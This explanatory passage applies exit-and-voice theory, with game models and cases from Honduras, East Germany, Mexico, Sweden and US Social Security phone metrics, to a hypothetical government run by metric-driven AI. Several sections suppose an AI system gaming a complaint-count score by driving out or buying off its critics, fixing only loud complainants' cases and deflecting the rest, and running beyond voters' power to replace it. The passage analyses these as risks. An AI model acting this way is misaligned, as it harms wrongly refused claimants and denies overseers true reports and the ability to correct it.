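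The case for Tiebout's model doesn't depend on everyone being able to move. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) gives the standard efficiency argument that wasteful local governments lose residents and fail, as inefficient firms do. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* adds that a competitive market needs only a minority of well-informed shoppers, whose choices put pressure on suppliers and so benefit everyone else. It uses a survey of over 500 households to argue that informed movers could put the same pressure on local governments.

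This argument works well for whatever movers check. If they compare taxes and schools, families who never move may get better schools. But few people choose a town by how it handles disputed welfare claims, and those with enough money to choose seldom expect to make one. Pressure from movers could even hurt claimants, since a town that spends less on correcting its mistakes can charge lower taxes.

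When better-off residents leave, they also take their taxes with them. Hirschman blames unequal access to exit, made worse by racial discrimination, for the ghettos and partial ruin of large American cities. The town loses revenue for its failures, as the theory requires, but the residents who couldn't leave share the loss.

### Leaving one public service

A parent can take a child out of a state school, and a patient can pay for a private doctor, without moving elsewhere, though both still pay taxes for the service they no longer use. Citizens have no such alternative in the cases where the argument about AI rule most depends on one, because no private firm can grant a residence permit or decide what someone owes in tax. People with money can hire an accountant or a lawyer to deal with the agency for them, which makes the monopoly easier to bear, but their case still goes to the same agency.

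Whether departures hurt the public service depends on how it is funded. A school with a fixed budget has more to spend on each remaining pupil when one leaves. The economist Milton Friedman proposed vouchers partly so that public money would follow the child and a school that lost pupils would lose income, as a firm does when it loses customers. Without vouchers, he argued, parents can express their views about schools only through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied, in a passage Washington Monthly quotes, that the direct way to express views "is to express them", and that democracy consists of building and improving those channels.

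Vouchers solve part of the problem by raising *V* from zero or less to a positive number. But an agency must still decide who is entitled to a voucher and for how much, and a family whose voucher never arrives again faces a monopoly.

### Voting out the government

The claim that citizens are captive doesn't distinguish the state from the government. The state is the lasting organization that makes law, collects taxes and employs officials. The government, in the sense used here, is the group of people who currently direct the state. Citizens of a democracy can't easily leave the state, but together they can replace the government. Customers of a monopoly can't vote to dismiss its directors, however unhappy they are.

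An election is a clumsy kind of collective switching. A bank customer can leave at any time over a single disputed payment, while a voter must wait for polling day and needs many others to agree. She also has only one vote to express her views on defence, schools and every other issue. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects claims from 2 per cent of voters, all of whom supported the governing party and now switch to its main rival. The gap between the parties changes by 4 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race but not one that the government was going to win by 10. The real effect would be smaller, because claimants would already have been divided between the parties and some would care more about other issues.

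But an election can benefit people who took no part in it, whereas a customer who leaves her bank benefits only herself. If voters install a minister who repairs the benefits office, the repair also helps claimants who didn't vote and could never have moved.

How much of this would still hold under metric-driven AI rule depends on which version a country adopted. If elected ministers can change what the AI system optimizes, or switch it off, citizens are about as captive as they are now. If the system chooses policy and no election can replace it, they are captive to both state and government. Less obviously, elections could continue but leave the winners able to do little about the system, for example because the department no longer employs anyone who knows how to decide a claim by hand, or because the supplier's contract outlasts the parliament.

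Step 5 is thus mostly right about the state but wrong about an elected government. It supports step 6, that the state's case is worse than the firm's, only if voters cannot remove or redirect the AI system.

### The lazy monopoly

Giving captive citizens more ways out can backfire, as Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* explains. The book grew out of his observation of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight, including peanuts travelling some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Contrary to his expectations, competition did not push the railways to improve, because the shippers who minded delays most moved their goods to the lorries and the pressure for reform went with them; "their voices were thus lost" (Lowenstein 2025). The lost revenue didn't worry the managers much, because the treasury could cover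 the deficit.

When a product's price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought it worth the old price, but when its quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued it most, because they notice the decline and will pay for something better. They are also the people most likely to write letters and demand meetings, so an organization can lose most of its critics even if few customers leave and it keeps most of its business.

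Hirschman saw the same pattern in the US Post Office. Customers who needed speed could pay for a telephone call or a telegram, which made slow mail more tolerable and left the Post Office freer to neglect people who couldn't afford the alternatives. Lowenstein updates the example with Federal Express and supposes that without it the Post Office "probably would have faced a mass riot".

Governments have used the same method on their opponents. Latin American rulers long encouraged critics to go into exile, and neighbouring republics took them in. Hirschman suggested that the right of asylum there almost amounted to a conspiracy to restrain voice. Colombia once had a law that paid former presidents the same number of US dollars if they lived abroad as pesos if they lived at home, when a dollar was worth several pesos. The law gave former presidents, who were well placed to make trouble for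 their successors, a financial reason to leave the country.

Hirschman called an organization that behaves like this a lazy monopoly. The exploitative monopolist of economics textbooks wants to keep its keenest customers because they would pay more, whereas a lazy monopolist would rather lose them because they are also the most demanding. It prefers a quiet life to the extra revenue, and may even give its critics a limited way to leave. Hirschman described the result as "an exploitation of the poor by the lazy".

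Having no exit can be better than having a limited one, but only if departures draw off the most alert and active members without making the organization improve, and those members could complain effectively if they had to stay. Closing the exit removes a useful pressure if departures do push the organization to improve, and it just traps more people in a bad service if their complaints would fail anyway.

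The Nigerian case fits the first condition better than the second. Hirschman could see that the railways stayed bad while shippers left, but he couldn't see what would have happened without the lorries. Angry merchants might have forced a reform, or their peanuts might have rotted at the station. The lorries were an improvement for merchants with a crop to sell.

### When the rich can leave an AI-run agency

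Suppose an AI system runs a public health service and decides which treatments to approve, and its score depends on how few complaints it receives. Each year it wrongly refuses treatment to 10,000 people. A thousand of them are wealthy and persistent, and file three complaints each. A third of the other 9,000 complain once, so the service receives 6,000 complaints in total.

Private insurance then becomes available at a price only the wealthy thousand can afford, and they all leave. Complaints fall from 6,000 to 3,000. The system's score improves greatly, although it still wrongly refuses the same 9,000 people. The service also loses the patients most likely to hire a lawyer or know a journalist.

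An organization that is optimizing hard can behave like a lazy monopoly. Hirschman's railway managers let their critics go because they preferred a quiet life. The AI system would get the same result because its score rewards fewer complaints. If it could also set policy, it might find it cheaper to subsidize private insurance for frequent complainers than to review refusals, which would be a modern equivalent of the Colombian pension.

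How the system behaves depends on how it is scored. A system scored on revenue would act more like the exploitative monopolist, keeping the wealthy patients and charging them for priority. A system scored on how many decisions in a random sample an outside doctor judged correct would gain nothing by losing its critics.

Banning private insurance would not necessarily help everyone who is refused treatment. Hirschman's first condition holds if the health service keeps its budget when patients leave, but the second is more doubtful. The wealthy thousand might challenge the rule behind their refusals and win a change that covered everyone. But the service could also approve their treatments one by one without changing the rule, much as call-centre software can route the angriest callers to better agents. It would then have to provide only 1,000 extra treatments instead of 10,000. A ban would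 help the other 9,000 only if something obliged the service to apply each correction to every similar case. Meanwhile, some of the thousand would be waiting for treatment they could have bought elsewhere.

### Competing corporate states

The most radical proposal for creating exit is *Patchwork* (2008), by the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, then writing as Mencius Moldbug. It imagines replacing today's countries with thousands of small sovereign states, each run by a joint-stock company. Yarvin described the design as "all 'exit', no 'voice'", because residents would have no say in how the company governed but could move to another state if they disliked it.

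The best argument for running a state as a company is that its shareholders profit when people want to live and work on its land. If the state ignored residents' complaints, it would lose tenants and its land would fall in value. A dictator has no share price in which he could see his mistakes, and often no heir who will suffer for them. With thousands of states close together, moving might also cost much less than emigrating does today.

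A move of 20 miles can still mean a new school, a new job and a house to sell. Companies would also choose their residents, and their incentive to treat people well would extend only to profitable ones. Somebody who costs more in services than she pays in rent has a negative *V* in every state, so she could be free to leave but find no state that would admit her.

The design also needs something to keep the borders open. A company with its own police could stop residents from leaving, as East Germany did. Yarvin can answer that nobody would move to a state known for trapping its residents. That would deter a company that hoped to grow, but it would do less to deter a failing one trying to keep its tenants. If such a company closed the border, residents without votes could neither leave nor lawfully dismiss the management.

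### Charter cities and Próspera

A charter city is a more modest version that adds one new jurisdiction to an existing country. In 2009, the economist Paul Romer proposed that developing countries let different institutions administer thinly populated land, which could attract investment and residents. People who prefer the old rules can stay where they are, so in principle the city adds a choice without taking one away.

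Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt at something like this. A company registered in Delaware created it in 2017 with initial capital of about $120 million, much of it from Silicon Valley investors, according to la diaria's *Próspera: la ciudad-empresa libertaria*. A Honduran law on special economic zones, known as ZEDEs, gave it wide powers over its own rules and taxes. According to la diaria's *Próspera: el "laboratorio libertario"*, the company claims more than 500 active firms and more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries.

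Honduran voters then elected Xiomara Castro president after she campaigned to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law behind them. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously declared the zones unconstitutional and ruled by eight votes to seven that they had been void from the start, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. Próspera took Honduras to international arbitration. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the claim at $10.7 billion, while La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026) gives $1.63 billion.

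Castro's successor, the conservative Nasry Asfura, seemed likely to be friendlier to investors. Honduras has rejoined ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, but the zones are still legally void, as Cruz (2026) explains in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. In September 2026, Próspera named its own civil prosecutor, and the attorney general disputed the appointment, according to Lopez (2026) in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. The attorney general's office then filed a criminal complaint accusing Próspera executives of treason and usurping public functions, as Quintero (2026) reports in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. On 22 September, the company proposed talks, first to establish which rules currently apply to it and then, if possible, to reach a friendly settlement. El Heraldo reports that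 the attorney general is willing to listen but says he must enforce the court's ruling.

The dispute shows that charter cities are vulnerable as a form of exit because they exist by permission of the state people are supposed to be exiting. Romer's idea requires a government to bind its successors, and in Honduras the successors refused to be bound. Supporters can fairly object that this punished investors who had relied on the law, while opponents can reply that Hondurans never agreed to the zones. Fernando García Rodríguez, who was Castro's commissioner against the zones and therefore not a neutral source, told la diaria that Próspera was trying to build a state within a state.

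Próspera also does little for Hondurans with a complaint against their government. Even if all 1,700 residents had come from elsewhere in Honduras, their move would have involved less than 0.02 percent of a population of more than 10 million. The company's own figures suggest that the zone has fewer than four residents per firm, so many of the firms may have come for its laws without moving many people there. That does not help a pensioner in Tegucigalpa whose pension has not been paid. She also cannot bring an international arbitration claim, as the investors could when the rules changed.

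### Overlapping jurisdictions

Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger tried to solve the problem of moving costs. In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), they proposed jurisdictions that each perform one function, such as schooling or waste disposal, and may cover the same territory. Individuals or whole communities could switch providers without moving. The jurisdictions would levy their own taxes and give members a vote, so the proposal keeps voice as well as exit. Switzerland already has something similar in school communes that are separate from ordinary municipalities.

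If it worked, a family could respond to bad schools by changing its school authority while keeping its house, doctor and police. That would bring *p*, the chance that bad treatment makes someone leave, much closer to what a firm faces. The authority would also learn what was wrong, which it rarely does from an ordinary election result.

Services that redistribute money are harder to arrange this way. Wealthy members have a reason to leave a welfare jurisdiction that takes more from them than it pays them, and those who remain must then pay higher taxes or accept lower benefits. Frey and Eichenberger would allow compulsory membership for some functions, as in countries where everyone must have health insurance but can choose the insurer. This stops people opting out of a service altogether, but they can still sort into rich and poor providers unless the rules also require providers to accept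 all applicants and share the costs of expensive ones.

The jurisdictions would also have to cooperate, and easy exit may make that harder. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models a federation whose member governments follow shared rules because the others punish cheating. A government that can leave may do so instead of accepting a severe punishment, so only mild punishments remain credible. In the basic model, halving the punishment doubles the cheating. The option to leave helps the members only if leaving is better than belonging to a union that works well. If leaving is merely tolerable, the option makes everyone worse off. The model is about governments, not dissatisfied citizens, but a system of overlapping jurisdictions would contain many governments for which leaving would be tolerable.

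Dividing responsibility among several authorities also carries a risk for complainants, because each authority can refer them to another. When schools, transport and care have separate authorities, a parent whose disabled child has no bus to school may hear from each that another is responsible.

### Comparison as a substitute for exit

Voters can also compare their government with others without moving. Tiebout noted in a footnote that a city manager may be under more pressure than a company manager to keep costs down, because the costs of competing towns are on the public record. Timothy Besley and Anne Case developed the idea in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995). Voters can't easily tell whether their taxes rose because the governor is wasteful or because costs went up everywhere, but the governor has a better excuse if taxes also rose in neighbouring states.

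This gives governors a reason to watch one another, which economists call yardstick competition. Besley and Case tested for it in US states from 1960 to 1988. Voters appeared to judge a governor's tax increases against those of neighbouring states, and governors who could stand for re-election followed their neighbours' tax decisions. Governors barred by term limits did not respond in the same way.

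Comparison has large advantages as a substitute for exit, because it costs a household almost nothing, doesn't favour the rich, and doesn't leave anyone behind when others go. But the evidence concerns taxes, which are easy to compare. An agency that deflects complaints may look better on complaint counts than an honest neighbour, so the comparison would need data the agency doesn't control, such as an auditor's sample of closed cases. Voters would also learn little from comparison if every state bought the same AI system, since every state would make the same mistakes and each governor could point to the others.

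The term-limited governors suggest that comparison might not discipline an AI administration that faces no elections, since it worked on politicians who could lose their jobs. Citizens could see in a league table that their AI administration was the worst of fifty, but unless a court, a legislature or some other body could replace it, they would learn only that they would prefer to live elsewhere.

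## Whether complaints have force when people cannot leave

Citizens who cannot leave can still complain, but the people who receive their complaints may have no reason to act on them. Some political scientists argue that a complaint works only if the person making it could leave. Others argue that people who cannot leave are the most likely to organize, and that governments find organized people hard to ignore.

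### A game between a government and one citizen

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns the first view into a game. The government has already taken something worth 1 from a citizen, such as a benefit payment. She can exit for a payoff of *E*, stay silent for a payoff of 0, or complain, which lowers her payoff by *c* because of the effort or risk involved. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between exiting and staying.

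*E* is positive if a citizen would be better off leaving than putting up with the loss, and negative if she would be worse off. *L* is what the government gains if she stays, including her taxes, work and political support.

| How the game ends | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the government responds | 1 − *c* | *L* |
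| She complains, the government ignores her and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. A citizen whose complaint has failed has lost *c* whether she stays or leaves, so she leaves only if *E* is above 0. The government can foresee her choice. If she would stay, it gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and *L* by responding, so it ignores her however much it values her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by responding, so it responds only if *L* is above 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only when *E* > 0 and *L* > 1.

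Suppose *L* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.2. A citizen with an *E* of 0.3 would leave if her complaint failed. The government prefers 1.5 to 1, so it would respond. She gets 0.8 by complaining, against 0.3 by leaving and 0 by staying silent, so she complains and recovers her benefit.

Suppose that *E* is −0.2. She would stay after a failed complaint, because her total would be −0.4 if she left and −0.2 if she stayed. The government gets 2.5 from ignoring her and 1.5 from responding, so it ignores her. She can predict this, so she stays silent. The government values both citizens equally, and they have lost the same benefit.

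Hirschman thought that people decide whether to leave partly by judging how well complaining would work. Clark and colleagues reverse this in their game, where a complaint works only when the government expects that the citizen would leave if the complaint failed. They see it as tragic that the government has the least reason to listen to people with nowhere better to go, who most need their complaints to succeed.

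However, besides emigration, their definition of exit also includes voting against the government, moving money abroad, working less and sending a child to a private school. Someone who will never leave the country can therefore have a positive *E* if she is willing to switch parties, although a government loses little from one vote.

The game also assumes that the government took the benefit deliberately and gains by keeping it. Hirschman was describing organizations that make mistakes by accident and would fix them if they knew. His assumption fits many complaints to public offices better. If a clerk mistypes a claimant's income, an office that aims to pay accurately will correct the error whether or not the claimant could move abroad, because the complaint gives the office information it needs. The game applies to metric-driven AI rule only if the system scores higher when the error stands,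 as it would if the error underpaid the claimant and the system were scored on keeping total spending low.

### What silence can mean

Four citizens who have all lost the same benefit show how little a complaint count reveals. Each faces a complaint cost of 0.2.

| *E* | *L* | What she does | Complaints recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Complains and gets the benefit back | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | Stays and says nothing | 0 |
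| 0.3 | 0.8 | Leaves, since the government would ignore her | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Leaves, although the government would have responded | 0 |

The fourth citizen is like a wealthy parent who could force a state school to improve but finds it easier to pay for a private one. All four citizens have a grievance, but the government recorded only one complaint and resolved it, so its performance looks perfect on paper.

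People who don't complain can also be content or even influential, and a complaints database may not distinguish them from claimants who have given up. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all. If it needs a citizen and she could leave, it doesn't take her benefit, so she never has to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen" and who were reported in the late 1990s to control 40 per cent of the country's stock market.

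Making complaints easier would not necessarily show which silent citizens are content and which are powerless. If *c* fell from 0.2 to 0.01, the captive citizen in the second row would still say nothing, because she expects the government to ignore her. She would complain only if she came to expect an answer. An agency that opens a free complaints line and receives few calls therefore cannot conclude that people are happy.

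People who cannot leave do complain. David Smith, the Massachusetts food-assistance claimant, called every day. Clark and colleagues can explain complaints like his by dropping the assumption that everyone knows everyone else's situation. People may complain because they overestimate how much the government needs them. The government may also not know who could leave, which protects those who can't.

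Suppose captive citizens and those who can leave both complain, and the government believes that a share *m* of complainers would leave if ignored. It then gets 1 + (1 − *m*)*L* on average from ignoring a complaint and *L* from responding, so it does better by responding if *m* is greater than 1/*L*. If *L* is 1.5, it will answer everyone as long as it believes more than two-thirds of complainers would leave; if *L* is 4, more than a quarter is enough. Captive citizens then get their benefits back because the government can't tell them apart from the others.

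Clark and colleagues therefore warn people who cannot leave to avoid revealing it. Hiding it would be hard if an administration linked tax, housing and family records. Software that can estimate from a caller's voice whether she will leave a phone company needs only different data to estimate whether a claimant has savings or relatives abroad. As these estimates improve, claimants who cannot leave benefit less from the presence of others who can.

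### Why captivity might make people organize

Leonard Schoppa, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, objects that Clark and colleagues' game leaves out the most important part of politics, the problem of how citizens come to act together. In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), he argues that people solve this problem more easily when they can't leave.

Each person would like a reform but would rather let others take the risks of demanding it. If only 50 people protest, they may achieve nothing and lose their jobs, but a protest of 50,000 may succeed with little danger to anyone. Whether a person joins depends on how many others she expects to join, so a small change in expectations can start a large protest where there was none.

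Schoppa takes an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers multiplying the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so the increase would give everyone the same reason to protest at the same time, and everyone knows it. Long residence also makes protest easier, because neighbours and workmates who have known each other for years can persuade one another to turn up, and people who frequently move don't form such ties.

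Protest can influence even a government that has no fear of losing power. A dictator doesn't know how much people can bear. If he doubles a price and sees residents starting to organize, he learns that he is near the limit and can stop. Even a selfish ruler can use this information, because he wants people to be able to pay taxes next year. Interests overlap more in a democracy, where the government also wants voters to prosper.

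Schoppa combines the two accounts in a single curve. Governments respond well when leaving is very easy, because the threat to leave is credible, and when leaving is impossible, because people organize. They respond worst in between, where leaving is too hard to be a credible threat but enough people can still leave that the rest don't organize. School vouchers in a town with three schools might produce this situation. The problem goes beyond that of the lazy monopoly, whose critics do leave, because many people in Schoppa's middle range neither leave nor complain.

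Schoppa derived the curve by reasoning rather than from data, and he calls for experiments to test it. The political theorist Mark Warren, whom Schoppa criticizes, expects people who cannot leave to stay silent if they lack money, education or time, since making oneself heard in a large country takes all three. Warren would give everyone an affordable way to switch providers.

The water example also differs from most complaints to a government office. A price increase reaches every household on the same day, but someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped gets a letter about their case alone. Smith could not have known from his letter or the recorded message how many other callers the agency was turning away. Claimants who cannot leave may still not organize, because each thinks the problem is hers alone. Schoppa's argument is therefore stronger for policies that visibly hurt many people than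 for errors in individual cases.

### The cost of ignoring a complaint

This reference's own small extension of the game incorporates Schoppa's objection. Let *v* be the government's loss from ignoring a complaint, for example through a strike, a court order or a scandal. Ignoring a captive citizen now brings the government 1 + *L* − *v*, and responding still brings *L*. The government therefore responds if *v* > 1, even though she can't leave.

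In the earlier example, the captive citizen had an *E* of −0.2 and the government an *L* of 1.5. If *v* is 1.3, the government gets 1.2 from ignoring her and 1.5 from responding. She can expect a response, so she gives up the 0.2 to complain and recovers her benefit.

Clark and colleagues do recognize that complaints can harm a government, but in their game this harm is the same whether or not the government responds, so it doesn't affect the decision. For example, a march that blocked the capital on Tuesday has done its damage whatever ministers decide on Wednesday. The cost *v* covers only the harm that results from refusing, such as a second march. Real protests do both kinds of harm, and the disagreement about captive citizens depends largely on how much of the harm a government can avoid by giving in.

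With *v* included, the game reduces to the break-even condition for firms. The government does better by deflecting when

*1 > pL + v*

where *p* is 1 if the citizen would leave and 0 if she would stay. The benefit takes the place of the refund *r*, the citizen's value to the government takes the place of the customer's future profit, and *v* takes the place of the expected penalty *qF*. For a captive citizen, only *v* remains. Votes belong in *L* or in *v* but not in both, or the calculation would count them twice.

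A ruler who wants to keep the benefit can try to lower *v*. Suppose the government reduces *v* from 1.3 to 0.8. Ignoring a complaint would then bring it 1.7, only slightly more than the 1.5 from responding. But the citizen foresees that she would get nothing, so she stops complaining. The complaint count falls to zero, and the government avoids the 0.8 loss and keeps both the benefit and the citizen, for a total of 2.5. It could spend almost the full value of the benefit on lowering *v* and still come out ahead.

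Deflection can lower *v* without visible repression. An office can answer each complaint separately, so that claimants don't discover they share a problem. It can keep a complaint on a chat service that never issues the formal decision a court needs before it can review the case. It can also settle quickly with the one claimant who has contacted a journalist. Long queues raise *c*, the burden of complaining. If *c* is greater than 1, a citizen won't complain even when the government would have responded.

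A high *v* doesn't guarantee that the right people get redress. It favours whoever can cause the most trouble, and a group defending an unfair privilege may cause more than a group with a valid grievance. Clark and colleagues make the same point about exit, since the benefit a government takes away may be one the citizen should never have had. Unlike a strike, a court order at least requires a judge to ask whether the complaint is justified.

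### East Germany in 1989

East Germany tests both views, because in 1989 its citizens went from having almost no way to leave to having one within a few months. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, most people complied with the regime, and most observers thought it was stable and fairly independent of popular support. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a route to the West. Crowds soon demonstrated in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the Communist Party eventually opened the Wall.

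In Clark and colleagues' account, complaints suddenly had force once the value of leaving (*E*) had risen above 0 for a large part of the population. The regime had always needed its citizens, but observers had underestimated that need (*L*) because, whether or not it needs them, a government ignores people who cannot leave.

The events also made Hirschman revise his own account. He had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, with departures weakening protest. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight and growing demonstrations together brought down the regime in 1989. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, had pointed out that this contradicted the earlier theory. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* proposes that the flight gave protesters a focal point. When thousands of people leave, those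 who remain can see that many others share their discontent, and can more easily guess that others will join a march.

Many protesters were not threatening to leave. Some shouted "we want out", but others shouted "we're staying here", and activists in Leipzig told Hirschman in 1992 that one meaning of this was "you won't get rid of us". In the extended game, those protesters were raising *v*, because they meant to go on making the country hard to govern.

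East Germany fits Schoppa's curve badly. For decades after the Wall went up, people had almost no way to leave, yet open protest was rare. The regime gave way when leaving was possible but still meant abandoning a home and a job, which is roughly where the curve predicts the least response. But protesting also became less dangerous in autumn 1989, as it became clear that Soviet troops would not intervene, so this case alone can't separate the effect of an open border from that of safer protest.

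Before 1989, East German officials manipulated both exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020) uses the state's secret database of prisoners to show that as economic opportunities in West Germany grew, more East Germans went to prison for trying to cross the border illegally. These opportunities made leaving more attractive, and the regime used prison to deter people from trying.

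Yet the regime also let some people leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* examines more than 500 randomly selected applications to emigrate and finds that officials were significantly more likely to approve applicants who had engaged in active opposition. By letting out the people most able to organize workers, a regime lowers *v* and keeps most of the population whose work it needs.

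### Emigration and organizing in Mexico and Sweden

Studies of emigration from Mexico and Sweden examine many localities instead of one national collapse, and they reach opposite conclusions. In Mexico, easier emigration seems to have weakened the people who stayed.

The land reform that followed the Mexican Revolution moved about half of the country's land from large estates to peasant villages. According to *Seminar Summary* (Frim-Abrams, 2024), an account of a talk by the political scientist Emily Sellars, villagers had to petition for land and risked violence from landowners and sanctions from officials while they waited. Many Mexicans emigrated instead, until the 1929 stock market crash closed off that option.

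Sellars (2016) compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the crash. Land reform lagged in high-emigration areas before 1929, but the pattern reversed after 1930. According to a University of Oxford summary, her later book follows Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and finds that organizing and land redistribution increased when leaving became harder and decreased when it became easier.

Sellars gives two reasons. People who could leave had less reason to take risks for an uncertain reform at home. Their neighbours, expecting them to go, thought a petition less likely to succeed and became less willing to sign it, even if they themselves could not leave. Landowners sometimes encouraged emigration to keep their estates.

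The comparison between areas rules out explanations that affected the whole country equally, such as a more sympathetic president. It does less to rule out an effect of returning migrants. Many Mexicans came back during the Depression, presumably to the villages they had left, and may have brought skills or expectations that helped those villages organize.

Clark and colleagues' argument implies that closing the exit should have made villagers easier to ignore, but the villagers got more land. The extended game can explain this if organized petitioners raised *v* above the value that officials placed on leaving the estates intact. Sellars's other case, El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s, is a reason not to generalize from that success. People who organized there faced severe repression, and the state had no equivalent of the Mexican petition process for settling the conflict.

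Evidence from Sweden points the other way. About a quarter of the country's population left over sixty years, mostly for the United States, according to Mounir Karadja on a World Bank blog. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, asked whether places that lost more people became more or less politically active. Poverty or bad employers might cause both emigration and strikes, so they looked for emigration that began by chance. Severe frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests in some municipalities, and people in those places who lived near an emigration port could leave more cheaply. Once a first group had gone, their letters and contacts led others to follow for decades.

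Municipalities where frost and a nearby port together led to early emigration later had more labour movement members, strikers and voters, and spent more on welfare. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that workers with contacts in America had a stronger bargaining position because they could get jobs there. This is close to the mechanism in the game, except that the employer takes the government's place.

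The Swedish finding is disputed. Frost and distance to a port can isolate the effect of emigration only if they did not affect later politics in any other way. In his comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), Per Pettersson-Lidbom objects that the study doesn't account for migration within Sweden. A bad harvest might also have pushed farm workers into Swedish towns, where unions could recruit them. He further criticizes the study's measurement of emigration and its statistical tests. The results are not robust, he concludes in the published abstract, which appears in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022). Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier draft of the comment in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020), arguing that his own proposed test contradicted his reasoning about measurement error. The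 Swedish result is therefore weaker evidence than its publication in a leading journal might suggest.

If both findings are right, *L* may explain the difference. Swedish employers who needed workers had reason to make concessions when those workers could emigrate to America. Mexican landowners facing demands for their estates, and local officials, were often content to see villagers go. Whether the option to emigrate strengthens or weakens people's demands would then depend on how much those in power want them to stay. This is a conjecture, because neither study measured how much employers or officials valued the people who might leave.

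### If a government needs its citizens less

AI could lower *L* by reducing a government's need for its citizens' work and taxes. The closest precedent is oil. Clark and colleagues argue that a government living on resource revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and that this depends on the share of its income that comes from resources, not the amount. A government that drew most of its income from a few AI companies might be in a similar position, although this extends their argument to a case they don't discuss. For example, a citizen's *L* of 1.5 might consist of 0.9 from her work and taxes and 0.6 from her political support. If automation removes two-thirds of the first part, *L* falls to 0.9 and the government stops responding to her, even if she could leave. Strikes would also hurt less if machines could do the strikers' jobs, so *v* would fall too. The strongest objection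 is that oil revenue didn't undermine democracy in Norway or Canada, which Clark and colleagues attribute to institutions that predated the money. Voters there could still remove a government that no longer needed their taxes. AI revenue might be similarly harmless in established democracies, if elections still decide who controls the system and courts can still enforce judgments against it. Rulers of a country without those institutions would have less reason to create them, because they could fund the state without their people's consent.

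## How governments without competitors have handled complaints

Agencies don't lose customers when they mishandle a stopped pension or a wrong tax bill, but they do sometimes improve. In the American, British and Chinese cases below, the pressure to improve came from legislators, auditors or higher-ranking officials, and its effect depended largely on what those people could see.

### Social Security's telephone line

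The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 70 million Americans. Most callers to its national number aren't complaining, and many just want a form or a replacement card, but someone whose payment has stopped waits in the same queues. Claimants can also formally appeal against a decision and eventually reach a judge, but many find out what went wrong by calling.

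In June 2025, staff for Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren timed their calls to the Social Security Administration (SSA) phone line. They waited an hour and 45 minutes on average, and many of the calls dropped. SSA's published average for that month was 13.3 minutes. Warren and SSA Commissioner Frank Bisignano agreed that the agency's inspector general should investigate, which led to the report *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

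The auditors recalculated the published figures from the call data and found them accurate. They also found that service had improved during fiscal 2025, the year to 30 September 2025. SSA served 68 million callers, 65 per cent more than the year before. The senator's staff and the agency got such different numbers because they were measuring different things, not because the agency had reported falsely, as some English water companies did.

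About 94 million calls reached the line that year:

| How the call ended | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| Employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| Caller or agency abandoned it | 23 million | 25% |
| Caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

According to the auditors, about 25 million calls ended without service. This is a count of calls, not people, so someone who got through on the fourth try accounts for three of them. About 58 per cent of attempts to reach an employee succeeded, if we count the 21.3 million calls abandoned in the queue and the busy messages as failures.

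Callers whose calls SSA records as "abandoned" have usually given up, after an average wait of between 22 and 38 minutes depending on the month. But the category also includes callers who never received the callback SSA had promised them. The agency cancels any callbacks left at the end of the day, so those callers have to start again the next morning.

### How a 95-minute wait became 15 minutes

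The Social Security Administration's main measure of phone service is the average speed of answer. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the caller back. If the caller accepts the first offer, the agency counts the wait as zero, however long the callback takes. The measure also leaves out everyone who hung up or heard a busy message.

The Social Security Administration's published average phone wait for fiscal 2025 was 15 minutes according to its inspector general's audit, or 15.9 minutes according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The 9.3 million callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov. Another 23.8 million people received callbacks after an average of 108.6 minutes according to the audit, or 111 minutes according to Nextgov.

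With these numbers we can rebuild the average. If callbacks count as zero, it is

*(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes*

which is close to the published figure. If callback time counts in full, it is

*(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes*

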